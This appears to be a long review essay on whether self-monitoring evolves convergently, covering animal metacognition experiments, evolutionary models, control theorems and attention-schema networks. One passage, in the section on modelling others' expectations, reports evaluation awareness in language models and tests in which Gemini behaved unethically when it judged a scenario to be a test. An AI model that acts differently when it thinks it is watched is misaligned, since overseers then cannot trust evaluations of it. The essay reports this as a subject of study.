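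Honeybees are the most distant relatives of humans in this literature. Perry and Barron, in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, gave bees a visual task of varying difficulty. According to Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices*, the bees could leave the chamber instead of choosing, and did so more often as the task got harder. An earlier conference abstract, Perry and Barron's *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (2012), reports that some bees, though not all, also did better when they could leave, and transferred the habit to a newly learned task.

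### Failures and weak cases

Capuchin monkeys' failures on self-monitoring tests are the most informative because researchers have so often tested them alongside macaques. In one experiment, capuchins had to judge how densely dots filled a box and could give an "uncertain" response when they couldn't tell. They rarely gave it, even when wrong answers brought a penalty. In tube tests, they looked into transparent tubes when they could already see the food, and into bent tubes where looking couldn't reveal anything. When looking took more effort, they looked less often, whether or not they needed to look.

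Capuchins don't fail completely, however. They gave the "uncertain" response somewhat more on hard trials after researchers changed the rewards. In another test, they had to go to a different room to collect a reward before they knew whether they had earned it, and their movements partly tracked whether they had been right. Capuchins are also unusually tolerant of risk, so they may sometimes know they are probably wrong and gamble anyway.

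Early studies of pigeons found no evidence of self-monitoring, but later ones using different tasks found some. In one experiment, dogs rarely checked the contents of a box before choosing, but in another they looked through a gap in a fence more often when they hadn't seen where a reward went. Lemurs failed the only tube test they have been given. Eaton and colleagues tested a single Arctic fox, a 13-year-old, which looked no more often when it needed to than when it didn't. In a second experiment, it didn't look at all.

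Any one of these failures is weak evidence, because humans can fail this kind of test too. Al Dowaji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The limits of metacognitive control during perceptual decision-making*, let people skip difficult visual judgements and expected this to reduce their errors. The participants used the option but did not become more accurate.

### Could simple learning explain the successes?

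The two signs of the opt-out task may not require metacognition. In 2008, the psychologist David Smith and his colleagues, who generally favour a metacognitive reading, published a simple model that produces both. Crystal explains how the model applies to his rat experiment. The rat hears a noise and forms an impression of its length. The pull of the "short" lever is strongest for the shortest impressions and weakens as they get longer, and the reverse is true of the "long" lever. Declining always earns some reward, so it has a small, constant pull. The rat chooses the option with the strongest pull.

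When an impression falls in the middle, the animal has only a weak tendency to press either lever, so it declines, which produces the first sign. The second sign appears because the same noise can seem clearly short on one trial and in between on another, and the in-between impressions are the most likely to lead to errors. Declining removes those trials, while forced tests keep them in. Crystal concludes that models like this undermine the case for metacognition in animals, including his own earlier case for it.

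Whether the simulated rat monitors itself depends on the definition. It declines when its tendencies to respond are weak, so it tracks and acts on something about its own state, much like a system that checks whether an internal number is above a threshold. But it has no second-order representation such as "I don't know this one".

A more damaging possibility is that the animal isn't tracking itself at all. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) distinguishes public signals, which an outside observer could also detect, from private ones, which only the animal can detect. The delay in Hampton's task is public, so a monkey could learn that tests after long delays usually go badly and decline them without consulting its memory. The number of shuffles in the jay experiment is also public.

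Researchers have used several controls against these explanations, which Subias and colleagues review:

- They gave macaques new tasks and new pictures, where old associations between a cue and a reward shouldn't help. The monkeys transferred the decline response.
- They held back all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that animals couldn't easily link a particular picture to a particular outcome.
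- They asked for the decision before the test appeared or after the animal had answered it, so that declining didn't compete directly with answering.
- They disrupted one macaque's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain. It still declined appropriately, although nothing on the screen gave the forgetting away.

Crystal replies that Smith's model also reproduces the results with delayed and scrambled rewards, and the behaviour of Hampton's monkeys when the delays were new or when no picture had appeared. Mike Le Pelley's more general model of associative learning reproduces the main results of several experiments. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) maintain in *Animal Metacognition* that associative mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly. Crystal proposes that proponents of metacognition write down an equally explicit model of it, and then find experiments for which the two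 kinds of model predict different results.

Brain experiments come closest to showing whether animals judge their confidence from an internal signal or from cues such as their own reaction times. When researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex in macaques, the monkeys' confidence judgements got worse but their answers didn't. In the study by Cai and colleagues, the monkeys used their reaction times as a cue only while that region was disrupted. If they had relied on reaction times all along, the disruption shouldn't have changed which cue they used. This is good evidence that macaques normally use an internal signal, though it doesn't show what the signal represents.

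The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects on that last question. He rejects the associative explanations in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue that an animal that opts out is estimating a risk and that an animal that looks into a tube is curious about the tube, so in both cases its thoughts are about the world. Proust (2019), in *From comparative studies to interdisciplinary research on metacognition*, accepts that animals may not represent their mental states as mental states, but holds that they can still monitor them reliably, which she calls procedural metacognition. Comstock (2019), in *What do we need to know to know that animals are conscious*, rejects both the associative account and Carruthers's alternative, and wants researchers to develop a test for conscious metacognition in humans before applying it to animals.

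Proust's weaker notion is enough for a functional question, and macaques very probably meet it. The evidence for apes is nearly as good. For the jays, rats and bees, researchers haven't ruled out public signals as thoroughly.

### How many times did it evolve?

Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, suggests that the wide spread of positive results across animals may be a sign of convergent evolution. Testing this would require a formal phylogenetic analysis, in which biologists map the species with and without metacognition onto the family tree and work out where it most probably appeared or disappeared. When Watson wrote, nobody had done this, partly because many classes of animal remained untested.

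Without such an analysis, we can infer little about the number of origins from the number of successful species. Among primates, the evidence for self-monitoring is strongest in apes and macaques, weaker in capuchins, and so far absent in lemurs. Humans, other apes and macaques are more closely related to each other than to capuchins, and lemurs are more distant still. So all the primates that clearly succeed could have inherited self-monitoring from one ancestor, which would count as a single origin. Subias and colleagues think it is too early for strong conclusions because these species took different tests, and lemurs might do better on tests that use smells than on tests that use tubes.

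Monkeys' mistakes also suggest a single origin. In 2017, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues showed macaques pictures with high or low contrast and then let them bet on their memory. The monkeys were more confident about the high-contrast pictures, but remembered them no better. Humans make the same kind of error, trusting their memory more when something is easy to see or process. Watson takes this shared error as a clue to common ancestry, because two species are less likely to evolve the same flaw independently than the same useful ability.

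Shared illusions about memory aren't conclusive evidence of shared descent. If things that are easy to process usually are remembered better, two lineages could have separately evolved the shortcut of judging memory by ease of processing, along with the errors it causes. At the end of 2024, Subias and colleagues knew of only one study that had looked for such illusions in nonhuman primates. Testing capuchins, or better still jays, would help. If a bird that evolved self-monitoring separately made the same mistakes as a monkey, those mistakes would no longer be good evidence of shared descent.

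Birds and bees would be much more independent cases than a second monkey species. The common ancestor of bees and primates lived before vertebrates existed and seems very unlikely to have monitored its memory. But the evidence gets weaker as the cases get more independent. Macaques have passed many controlled tests but are close relatives of humans, whereas the bee result rests on a subset of bees and one kind of behaviour.

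The trait is also vague, since "avoids hard choices" covers both a macaque consulting its memory and a bee responding to how similar two shapes look. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) questions the field's habit of treating metacognition as one element of a general intelligence that evolved repeatedly, as wings did. Biologists count eyes as convergent only if the recurring details match and shared machinery doesn't explain them. No pair of lineages has yet been clearly shown to meet that standard for self-monitoring. More than one origin is plausible, and perhaps likely if the bird results hold up.

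### When self-monitoring pays

Watson simulates how natural selection would act on animals that faced opt-out tasks all their lives. Each simulated animal makes 100 decisions. If it opts out, it gets 1 unit. If it opts in, it gets a reward *R* when it succeeds and nothing when it fails.

The chance of success, *P*, changes from one decision to the next. The model draws it from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

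*P* ~ Beta(*μφ*, (1 − *μ*)*φ*)

Here *μ* is the average chance of success, and *φ*, the precision, controls how tightly the chances cluster around *μ*. At *μ* = 0.5 and *φ* = 2, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. At *φ* = 20, about two thirds lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

Two inherited traits determine what the animal does. Metacognition, *M*, runs from 0 to 1 and sets how accurately it can judge its chance of success. Its judgement *J* comes from a normal distribution centred on the truth, with a standard deviation of 1 − *M*:

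*J* ~ Normal(*P*, 1 − *M*)

Bias, *B*, runs from −1 to 1 and pushes every judgement up or down by a fixed amount. The animal opts in if its final estimate, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the safe payoff:

(*J* + *B*) × *R* > 1

The model keeps the estimate *J* + *B* between 0 and 1. An animal with a large positive bias nearly always opts in, and one with a large negative bias nearly always opts out, however good its metacognition. At the end of its life, its fitness is the sum of its payoffs minus a cost for the brain tissue that metacognition needs:

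fitness = total payoff − *cM*

Animals then reproduce in proportion to their fitness, with small random mutations in both traits. Watson ran the model 36 times for every combination of three average success rates (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), five precisions (from 1 to 20), four rewards (from 1.5 to 4) and four costs (5, 10, 15 and 20).

When the average success rate is 0.5 and a success earns 2 units, an animal that always opts in averages 100 units over 100 decisions. One that always opts out also earns 100, at 1 unit per decision. An animal with perfect self-knowledge opts in only when its chance of success is above 0.5. If all chances are equally likely, it opts in on half of its decisions, with an average chance of 0.75. Those decisions earn an average of 1.5 units each and the rest earn 1, for a total of 125. Perfect self-knowledge therefore gains 25 units, which is more than the highest cost.

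If the precision is 20, the animal still opts in half the time, but its average chance of success on those decisions is only about 0.588, so it earns about 108.8 units. The gain of 8.8 covers a cost of 5 but not 10, 15 or 20, so in most of these settings an animal does better with a fixed habit and no metacognition.

The same calculation shows what happens when success is rarer and the reward is larger:

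| Average success | Reward | Precision | Fixed habit earns | Perfect self-knowledge earns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 100 | 108.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 141.3 | 41.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 115.2 | 15.2 |

These gains are upper limits, because even an animal with *M* = 0 gets a very rough reading of its chances in this model. With the evenly spread chances in the first row, that reading is worth about 6.5 units, so going from no metacognition to full metacognition adds only about 18.5 units, slightly less than the highest cost.

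In the simulations, high metacognition evolved either in an uncertain environment, with moderate average success and a precision close to 1, or on a task that was hard but very rewarding, with an average success rate of 0.25 and a reward above 2. It evolved most strongly in the second case, and with a reward of 4 it evolved for almost all precisions and costs. Watson argues that no fixed habit can exploit such a task, so individuals benefit from noticing the rare occasions when the task is easy. A possible example is an omnivore that can always eat plants but sometimes has a good chance of catching prey.

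In every row of the table, opting in and opting out are worth the same on average, which is when better information is most likely to change an animal's decision. When always opting in or always opting out is clearly better, self-knowledge adds little. For example, with an average success rate of 0.75, a reward of 4 and a precision of 2, an animal that always opts in earns about 300 units, and perfect self-knowledge would add only about 2. Watson found only weak selection on metacognition in this setting, and suggests that capuchins may have evolved in similar conditions.

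The five rats that rarely declined were in a similar position. A correct choice earned six pellets and declining earned three, which is a reward of 2. With only two levers, guessing gave them a 0.5 chance of success, so even perfect self-knowledge would have gained them nothing.

The model predicts when metacognition would spread given a certain burden on the animal, but the size of that burden is an assumption. Hampton says that researchers have barely begun to study this burden. Giving macaques a second task at the same time harms their judgements about their own performance more than the performance itself, which suggests that monitoring uses scarce mental resources.

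Watson also points out that the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success. The model favours good estimates of an uncertain payoff, whether or not they are about the animal itself. A jay that counted shuffles would do as well as one that checked its memory if the count predicted its success equally well. Selection would favour self-monitoring over reading such cues only where an animal's own state predicts success better than anything it can see, and by enough to outweigh any extra disadvantages.

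## Does theory say that a capable system must monitor or model itself?

Watson's model covers one kind of choice, but several broader arguments, some of them theorems, would apply to any capable system, whatever its history. None of them proves that such a system must monitor or model itself, so we still need to count lineages and training runs. They do show that some kinds of task make particular forms of self-monitoring hard to avoid.

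### Predicting well requires calibration

In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so confident mistakes produce a high loss.

Suppose "yes" follows a certain question 70% of the time and "no" follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its expected loss is

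*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3567 + 0.3 × 1.2040 = 0.611. At *q* = 0.9, the model does somewhat better when the answer is "yes" but much worse when it is "no", and the expected loss rises to 0.7 × 0.1054 + 0.3 × 2.3026 = 0.765. Underconfidence also raises the loss, to 0.693 at *q* = 0.5. The slope of the loss curve, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the loss is lowest. Whatever the true chance is, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving that chance. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

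Training of this kind therefore pushes any system toward calibration. But the 0.7 describes what follows the question. A program that kept a tally of past answers would arrive at the same number without representing anything about itself, and a network can likewise map the question directly to 0.7. A second-order representation would require some part of the network to represent that 0.7 as the network's own uncertainty. Adding this would not lower the loss, which is already as low as it can be.

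Pretraining also rewards matching the text rather than the truth. If 70% of writers repeat a myth, a calibrated model gives the myth a probability of 70%. Because people rather than the model wrote nearly all of the text, pretraining doesn't score the model on whether it can predict when its own answers would be wrong.

Many tasks don't even require calibrated probabilities, only the likelier answer, but a task with varied stakes requires much more. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers an agent that bets on whether some event will happen. If every bet is at even odds, the agent should bet on the event whether its chance is 51% or 99%, so it can bet perfectly without knowing which. If it can instead choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and those chances vary enough, it has to know roughly how likely the event is to choose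 well. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, an observer could work out the event's probability to within about 5 percentage points from a perfect bettor's choices.

### What a good controller has to model

Another set of arguments starts from control. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator acting on a system, such as a thermostat in a room. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby define good regulation as making outcomes vary as little as possible, meaning that their entropy is as low as possible.

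Suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, with different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more uniform by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall. So all of an optimal regulator's actions in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Varying them serves no purpose, so the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state. Its actions are a function of the system's states, which is all that "model" means in Conant and Ashby's theorem.

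That is a very weak sense of "model". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that only copied the system's state would count as a model. Conant and Ashby allow that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they consider these unnecessarily complex. Their proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and that the state and the regulator's action fully determine the outcome. Wentworth removes the first assumption, and a later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, removes the second.

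Wentworth then changes the set-up so that the regulator does need a model. For example, someone might study the evening sky, write a short note, and forget everything else. In the morning, they must use the note to make a decision. If the decision is always whether to take an umbrella, the note only needs to contain "yes" or "no". But if it could be any of a hundred decisions, some of which would go badly wrong in light rain, the note has to include the probabilities of different kinds of weather.

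Wentworth proves that under four conditions, the note must be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states, given the evidence:

- The regulator has to make the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to keep some of it for later.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can pose many different problems. For any two distributions, at least one of these problems has a different best answer under each.

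*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals. The agent acts in a world with finitely many states and always sees which state it is in. From any given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. For every goal made of up to *n* successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent.

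Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time. The agent will push it 100 times and must commit at the start to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A good agent commits to "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and to "at most *k*" when *k* is 90, and it switches at about 70. An observer can estimate the door's probability by varying *k* and finding where the agent switches, so the agent's policy must contain this information in some form.

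If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when *n* is 101 and about 2 points when *n* is 1,001. An agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no world model. Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent can't fully see, and to less general agents.

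These results are much better than the original regulator theorem. However, Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### From a model of the world to a model of the self

All of these models describe the environment. An agent that satisfies the world-model theorem has to know what would happen after each possible action, but not which action it will take. Nayebi's tests prescribe the actions, and the agent only bets on the results. An agent could do perfectly on all of these tasks and still be unable to predict its own behaviour.

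One way to extend the theorems to some facts about the agent is to count it as part of the world. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for describing the cognitive abilities of AI systems, suggests that a system's knowledge of its own abilities and habits could be considered a special case of world knowledge.

Suppose a robot's gripper may be worn. Lifts succeed 80% of the time with a good gripper and 20% of the time with a worn one. The robot can't see the wear, but it has dropped several boxes today, and it must bet on whether its next lift will succeed. If its memory doesn't distinguish days with many drops from days with few, it will bet the same way on both. When good and worn grippers are equally common, it will win half its bets, whereas a robot that kept track would win 80%. Nayebi proves a general bound of this kind, so a robot that bets well enough must have a memory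 that tracks the state of its gripper.

The robot has to track part of itself, but only because the bets depend on the gripper. Nayebi acknowledges that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. The robot also doesn't need privileged access, since anyone who saw the dropped boxes could draw the same conclusion.

One of Nayebi's results is that agents facing a mixture of situations need persistent internal variables to track which situation they are in. Nayebi compares these variables to functional features of emotion. This result sounds closer to a self-model, but the variables track the agent's situation, not the agent itself.

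Even a system that only regulates itself may not need a self-model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define a good regulator as a system that, from some starting point, can keep its surroundings or itself within acceptable limits indefinitely. A thermostat regulates its surroundings, while an animal regulates its own body temperature. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs are about the environment even when the system is regulating itself, and they can be trivial, since a doorstop meets the definition with a single belief that never changes.

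*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI, a mathematical ideal of general intelligence that has no model of itself as part of the world and treats itself as acting on its environment from outside. AIXI shows that theorists have defined extreme competence without including a self-model, but it is incomputable, so it can't show that a real machine would manage without one.

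### Deciding when to stop thinking

Real systems have limited time, so they have to decide when to stop working on a problem. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats this as a separate decision problem. At each point, the system can run another computation, which carries some penalty, or stop and act on what it has found. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation in the standard way, as the expected improvement in the system's decision minus the penalty for computing. Once no computation has a positive value, the system should stop.

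Suppose a game program has a safe move that wins half the time and an unfamiliar move whose chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can simulate the unfamiliar move any number of times. After *s* wins in *n* simulations, its estimate of that chance is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After 5 wins in 10 simulations, the unfamiliar move's estimated chance of winning is 0.5, the same as the safe move's. One more win would raise the estimate to 0.538, and the program would choose the unfamiliar move. After one more loss, it would choose the safe move and still have a 0.5 chance of winning. Both results are equally likely, so one more simulation adds about 0.019 to the program's expected chance of winning. After 9 wins in 10, the estimate is 0.833. Even a loss would only lower it to 0.769, and the program would still choose the unfamiliar move, so one more simulation by itself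 adds nothing to its expected chance of winning.

To stop at the right time, the program has to track how far its own deliberation has progressed. This makes the argument more relevant to self-monitoring than the theorems about world models. The argument also applies to AI agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that these agents have to judge how much effort a task will take, when to verify something, and when they have finished.

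However, working out how long to think also takes time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that this can be appreciably harder than solving the original problem. The system would then have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. In practice, it has to approximate.

The approximation can be crude. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian consider a system that doesn't know its deadline. It runs programs designed for deadlines of one second, two seconds, four, eight and so on, until time runs out. On a machine four times as fast, this fixed schedule does at least as well as the best program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. When a deadline ends the process, the system doesn't need to estimate how close it is to a good answer. But a machine four times as fast is expensive if computing is already the main cost,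 and a system that could recognise easy problems would save much of that expense.

Language models became good at reasoning without becoming good at deciding when to stop. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that models used 5 to 20 times more computation on simple tasks with no gain in accuracy, mainly because they checked and explored too much. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that agents still lacked a way to judge how hard a task is using little computation. Later models may well do better, but these results show that a system can be capable and still be bad at this.

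Models have some internal signal connected with stopping. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) identified directions in a model's activations that lead towards the end of its reasoning. Pushing the activations that way shortened the reasoning, and pushing them the other way lengthened it. Gentle pushes changed accuracy by only about 1%. This shows that the signal helps control when the model stops, but not that it measures how much progress the model has made.

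### Modelling what others expect

A 2026 essay, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, argues that intelligent systems develop metacognition because they have to deal with each other. In one example, a chess player leaves a piece undefended and sees that the opponent hasn't noticed. The player makes the next move quickly, because a long pause would suggest there was something to notice. To do this, the player has to think about how they look to the opponent.

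The essay applies the same reasoning to language models. Post-training rewards responses that people like, so models learn to predict what their users want, including what users expect of the model. Those expectations are about the model, so representing them requires the model to represent itself in some way. As evidence, the essay cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which has appeared in models from different companies.

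It also discusses tests by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. Gemini tended to behave this way when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation, but not when it thought the scenario was a trap. So its behaviour seems to depend partly on what it thinks the experimenters want.

Recognising a test is an inference about the world, so it is weak evidence that models monitor their internal states. Other people's expectations are also mostly public. The chess player has to know what a pause reveals but doesn't need to know how their brain chose the move. Similarly, a language model could learn from human text exactly how people see AI assistants and still be unable to tell when it is guessing.

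The spread of evaluation awareness across companies also doesn't show that it was bound to appear. Like the *Anolis* lizards, the models are not independent cases. They share training text, some of which discusses AI tests.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the social argument. An agent can't accurately predict other agents that are trying to predict it unless it considers what they expect it to do. The paper's agents therefore predict their own actions along with everything else.

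This can help when agents are similar. Suppose two copies of a system play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own, both will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does, and each will get 1 point. If each expects the other to choose as it does, both will cooperate and get 3.

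Meulemans and colleagues show that self-prediction makes this kind of cooperation possible, but they don't show that every capable agent must predict itself. Their agents learn about themselves the same way they learn about everything else, by updating on a record of actions and observations. An observer with the same record and initial beliefs could make the same predictions. The argument therefore supports a self-model that predicts behaviour, but it is no reason to expect privileged access.

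The more general abilities involved may not require social life. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation goals, with no other agents present, could have been enough to produce world models that also support social reasoning.

### Does robust agency need a self?

The most ambitious argument is that a system can act robustly in a changing or hostile world only if it actively maintains a self. A bacterium, for instance, survives by keeping its internal chemistry within limits, which requires a boundary between itself and its surroundings. An agent with opponents also has to decide which threats are worth thinking about, so there must be something that expends the effort of thinking and weighs it against the benefits. On this view, AI systems that keep learning after release will also need a stable self, or their changes will eventually make them incoherent.

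The argument changes the meaning of "self" partway through. A bacterium maintains itself physically without having to represent itself. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of self-regulation and yields only a model of the environment. The point about resource use repeats the argument from limited computation and has the same weaknesses.

The claim about systems that change is more promising. A robot with a damaged leg will plan badly if it relies on an old description of its abilities, and so will an AI agent whose abilities have changed since someone wrote its instructions. Such systems have good reason to keep a self-model up to date, but only if they plan using knowledge of their own abilities. A simpler system could try different actions and repeat whatever works.

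### Fixed rules and outside checks

In each case, a fixed rule or a check from outside could do at least some of the same work:

| Argument | What it supports | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Calibrated probabilities for the next token | A tally of past outcomes |
| Control | A model of the environment, including any facts about the agent that its tasks depend on | A fixed response, if one action is always good enough |
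| Limited computation | An estimate of one's own progress | A time limit or a doubling schedule |
| Other agents | Predictions of one's own behaviour and how it looks to others | A rule such as "always act as if someone is watching" |
| Robust agency | Up-to-date knowledge of one's own abilities | Regular tests and repairs by an operator |

These alternatives show that self-monitoring isn't strictly necessary, but not that training would usually find them first or that they would work as well. A program that runs a model's code can catch errors that the model is confident about, but many tasks can't be checked this way. A time limit wastes effort on easy problems and cuts off hard ones. Self-monitoring is most likely to be worth having when problems vary a lot, outside checks are slow or unavailable, and the system's own state predicts its success better than anything visible in the problem.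 Watson's model pointed to this last condition in animals.

The case is strongest for an estimate of one's own progress, which is useful in almost any long task. A model of one's own behaviour is useful in fewer situations, mainly those involving other agents or changes in one's own abilities. None of the arguments gives a reason to expect a language model to notice when someone adds a vector to its activations. No task in ordinary training depends on noticing this, so if models can do it, the ability is probably a by-product of something else they learned.

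## Does self-monitoring arise in systems trained without human text?

A language model could have learned self-monitoring from people's writing. Self-monitoring in a network trained without human text, such as one trained only on observations of a ball falling down a grid, would therefore be far more independent evidence of convergence than self-monitoring in another chatbot.

However, researchers often build a self-model into the network or train the network on a task that requires one. Such experiments can show that a self-model is useful or that training can produce one, but not that self-monitoring tends to arise. To show that, researchers have to leave self-monitoring out, reward something else, and see whether it appears, which very few have done.

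### An agent that tracks its own attention

Much of this work starts from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. According to the theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention (the schema), much as it controls the arm using a model of the body.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested this on an agent built from a network with three layers of 200 neurons. The agent moves a paddle to catch a ball falling down a 10-by-10-pixel grid. Noise turns about half of the pixels black at every step, except inside a 3-by-3 spotlight that the agent can move, so it has to keep the spotlight on the ball to see it clearly. A second grid, the attention schema, shows the agent where its spotlight is.

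After 150,000 training games, five agents averaged about 3.5 points out of 5 for keeping the spotlight on the ball, while agents trained with the second grid blank averaged about 0.4. The latter could have located the spotlight in the first grid, where it appears as a patch without noise, but they mostly failed to. Wilterson and Graziano accept that more training or a larger network might have changed this. The result shows that a built-in schema is useful. The agents without it are the better test of whether one arises, and they didn't develop a good substitute.

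In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) gave the agent more freedom by letting it move a black square on the second grid separately from the spotlight. The agent earned points for tracking and catching the ball, but none for what it did with the square.

With noise in half the pixels, their agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking and 1.73 out of 2 for catching. An agent whose square always matched its spotlight did about equally well. When the experimenters randomised the square's moves, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03, so the agent relied on the square.

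To find out what information the agent could get from the square, Piefke and colleagues trained other networks to identify which of 64 positions the spotlight was in. These networks were right 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81% of the time when they also had the square. The square provided useful information about the spotlight's movements, though it didn't copy them exactly.

The square helped most at intermediate noise levels. When noise blackens every pixel outside the spotlight, for example, the spotlight is already obvious and the square adds little. This fits the theoretical expectation that tracking one's own state helps when the surroundings don't already reveal it.

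Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing self-monitoring that wasn't directly trained, but its design made that much easier. The square was the same size as the spotlight, started every game in the same place and could make the same three moves. Even a square that moved at random revealed the spotlight's position 40% of the time, compared with 61% for the trained agent's square. Piefke and colleagues had also removed the memory that the original agent had, and they note that an agent with a memory might need the square less. They trained only one agent at each of five noise levels.

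### Do attention schemas help agents cooperate?

Graziano's theory also predicts that a model of one's own attention helps in predicting others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta et al., 2023) tested this in games where agents work together to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. It compared five ways of connecting an agent's attention to a control module. In the version closest to the theory, the module learned to predict the agent's attention and could suppress parts of it. This version did best across 10 runs, but the paper calls its advantages "marginal" and the results preliminary.

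Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted this design and found larger effects. They trained networks to classify pictures, and trained some to predict their own attention as well. They then recorded each network's attention, scrambled half the recordings, and trained other networks to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

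| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Recorded network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Having a schema mainly made a network easier for other networks to interpret. It also made a network better at interpreting others, but mostly when those networks had a schema too.

The schema networks also switch off some of their attention scores completely, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this step. This could explain the larger effect, because a pattern with gaps may be easier to distinguish from a scrambled version, even if the network cannot predict itself.

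In a second task, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. They earned points for newly coloured pixels, but fewer if both chose the same ones. Pairs averaged 2.04 points when both networks had schemas, 1.91 when only one did, and 1.76 when neither did. On their own, networks with schemas classified pictures no better than networks without them.

An attention schema, or model of attention, seems to help whenever a task depends on knowing where attention is, and cooperative tasks are only one such case. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues claim in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that attention schemas have consistently improved performance on cooperative tasks, but two of the four studies they cite are the ball-catching experiments, in which a single agent plays alone. Those experiments also found by far the largest benefits, which is evidence against the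 idea that a schema helps most when several agents are involved.

In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, a later project that Liu also worked on, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) made the schema a module inside a transformer. The module compresses the transformer's attention patterns into a limited set of codes and then reconstructs them. They report faster learning and more accurate classification, including on noisy images. However, forcing attention into a few standard patterns could filter out noise without giving the network any knowledge of itself. In all three projects, the researchers built the schema in and trained it.

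### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained ordinary classifiers to predict some of their own activations as a second task. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

total loss = *w*₁ × classification loss + *w*₂ × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

A network can reduce the second error by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. Suppose an activation is always −2 or 2 and the network always predicts 0, so the squared error is 4. If the network shrinks the activation to −1 or 1 while still predicting 0, the error falls to 1, although the network has learned nothing about itself.

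The networks did become simpler when Premakumar and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews (which are human text). The weights in the final layer became less spread out, and a more formal measure of complexity, which estimates how many dimensions a network effectively uses, also fell. Accuracy on the digits didn't improve, and the smallest networks failed to learn them properly when training put too much emphasis on self-prediction.

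The researchers trained the networks to do this self-prediction, and it required very little self-knowledge. In the digit networks, the final layer had to predict the layer directly before it, which was also its input, so it could have succeeded by copying that input.

The finding led to a hypothesis about cooperation, that when a network simplifies itself, it also becomes easier for others to predict. This hypothesis partly motivated the experiments by Farrell and colleagues, whose results on recorded attention are consistent with it.

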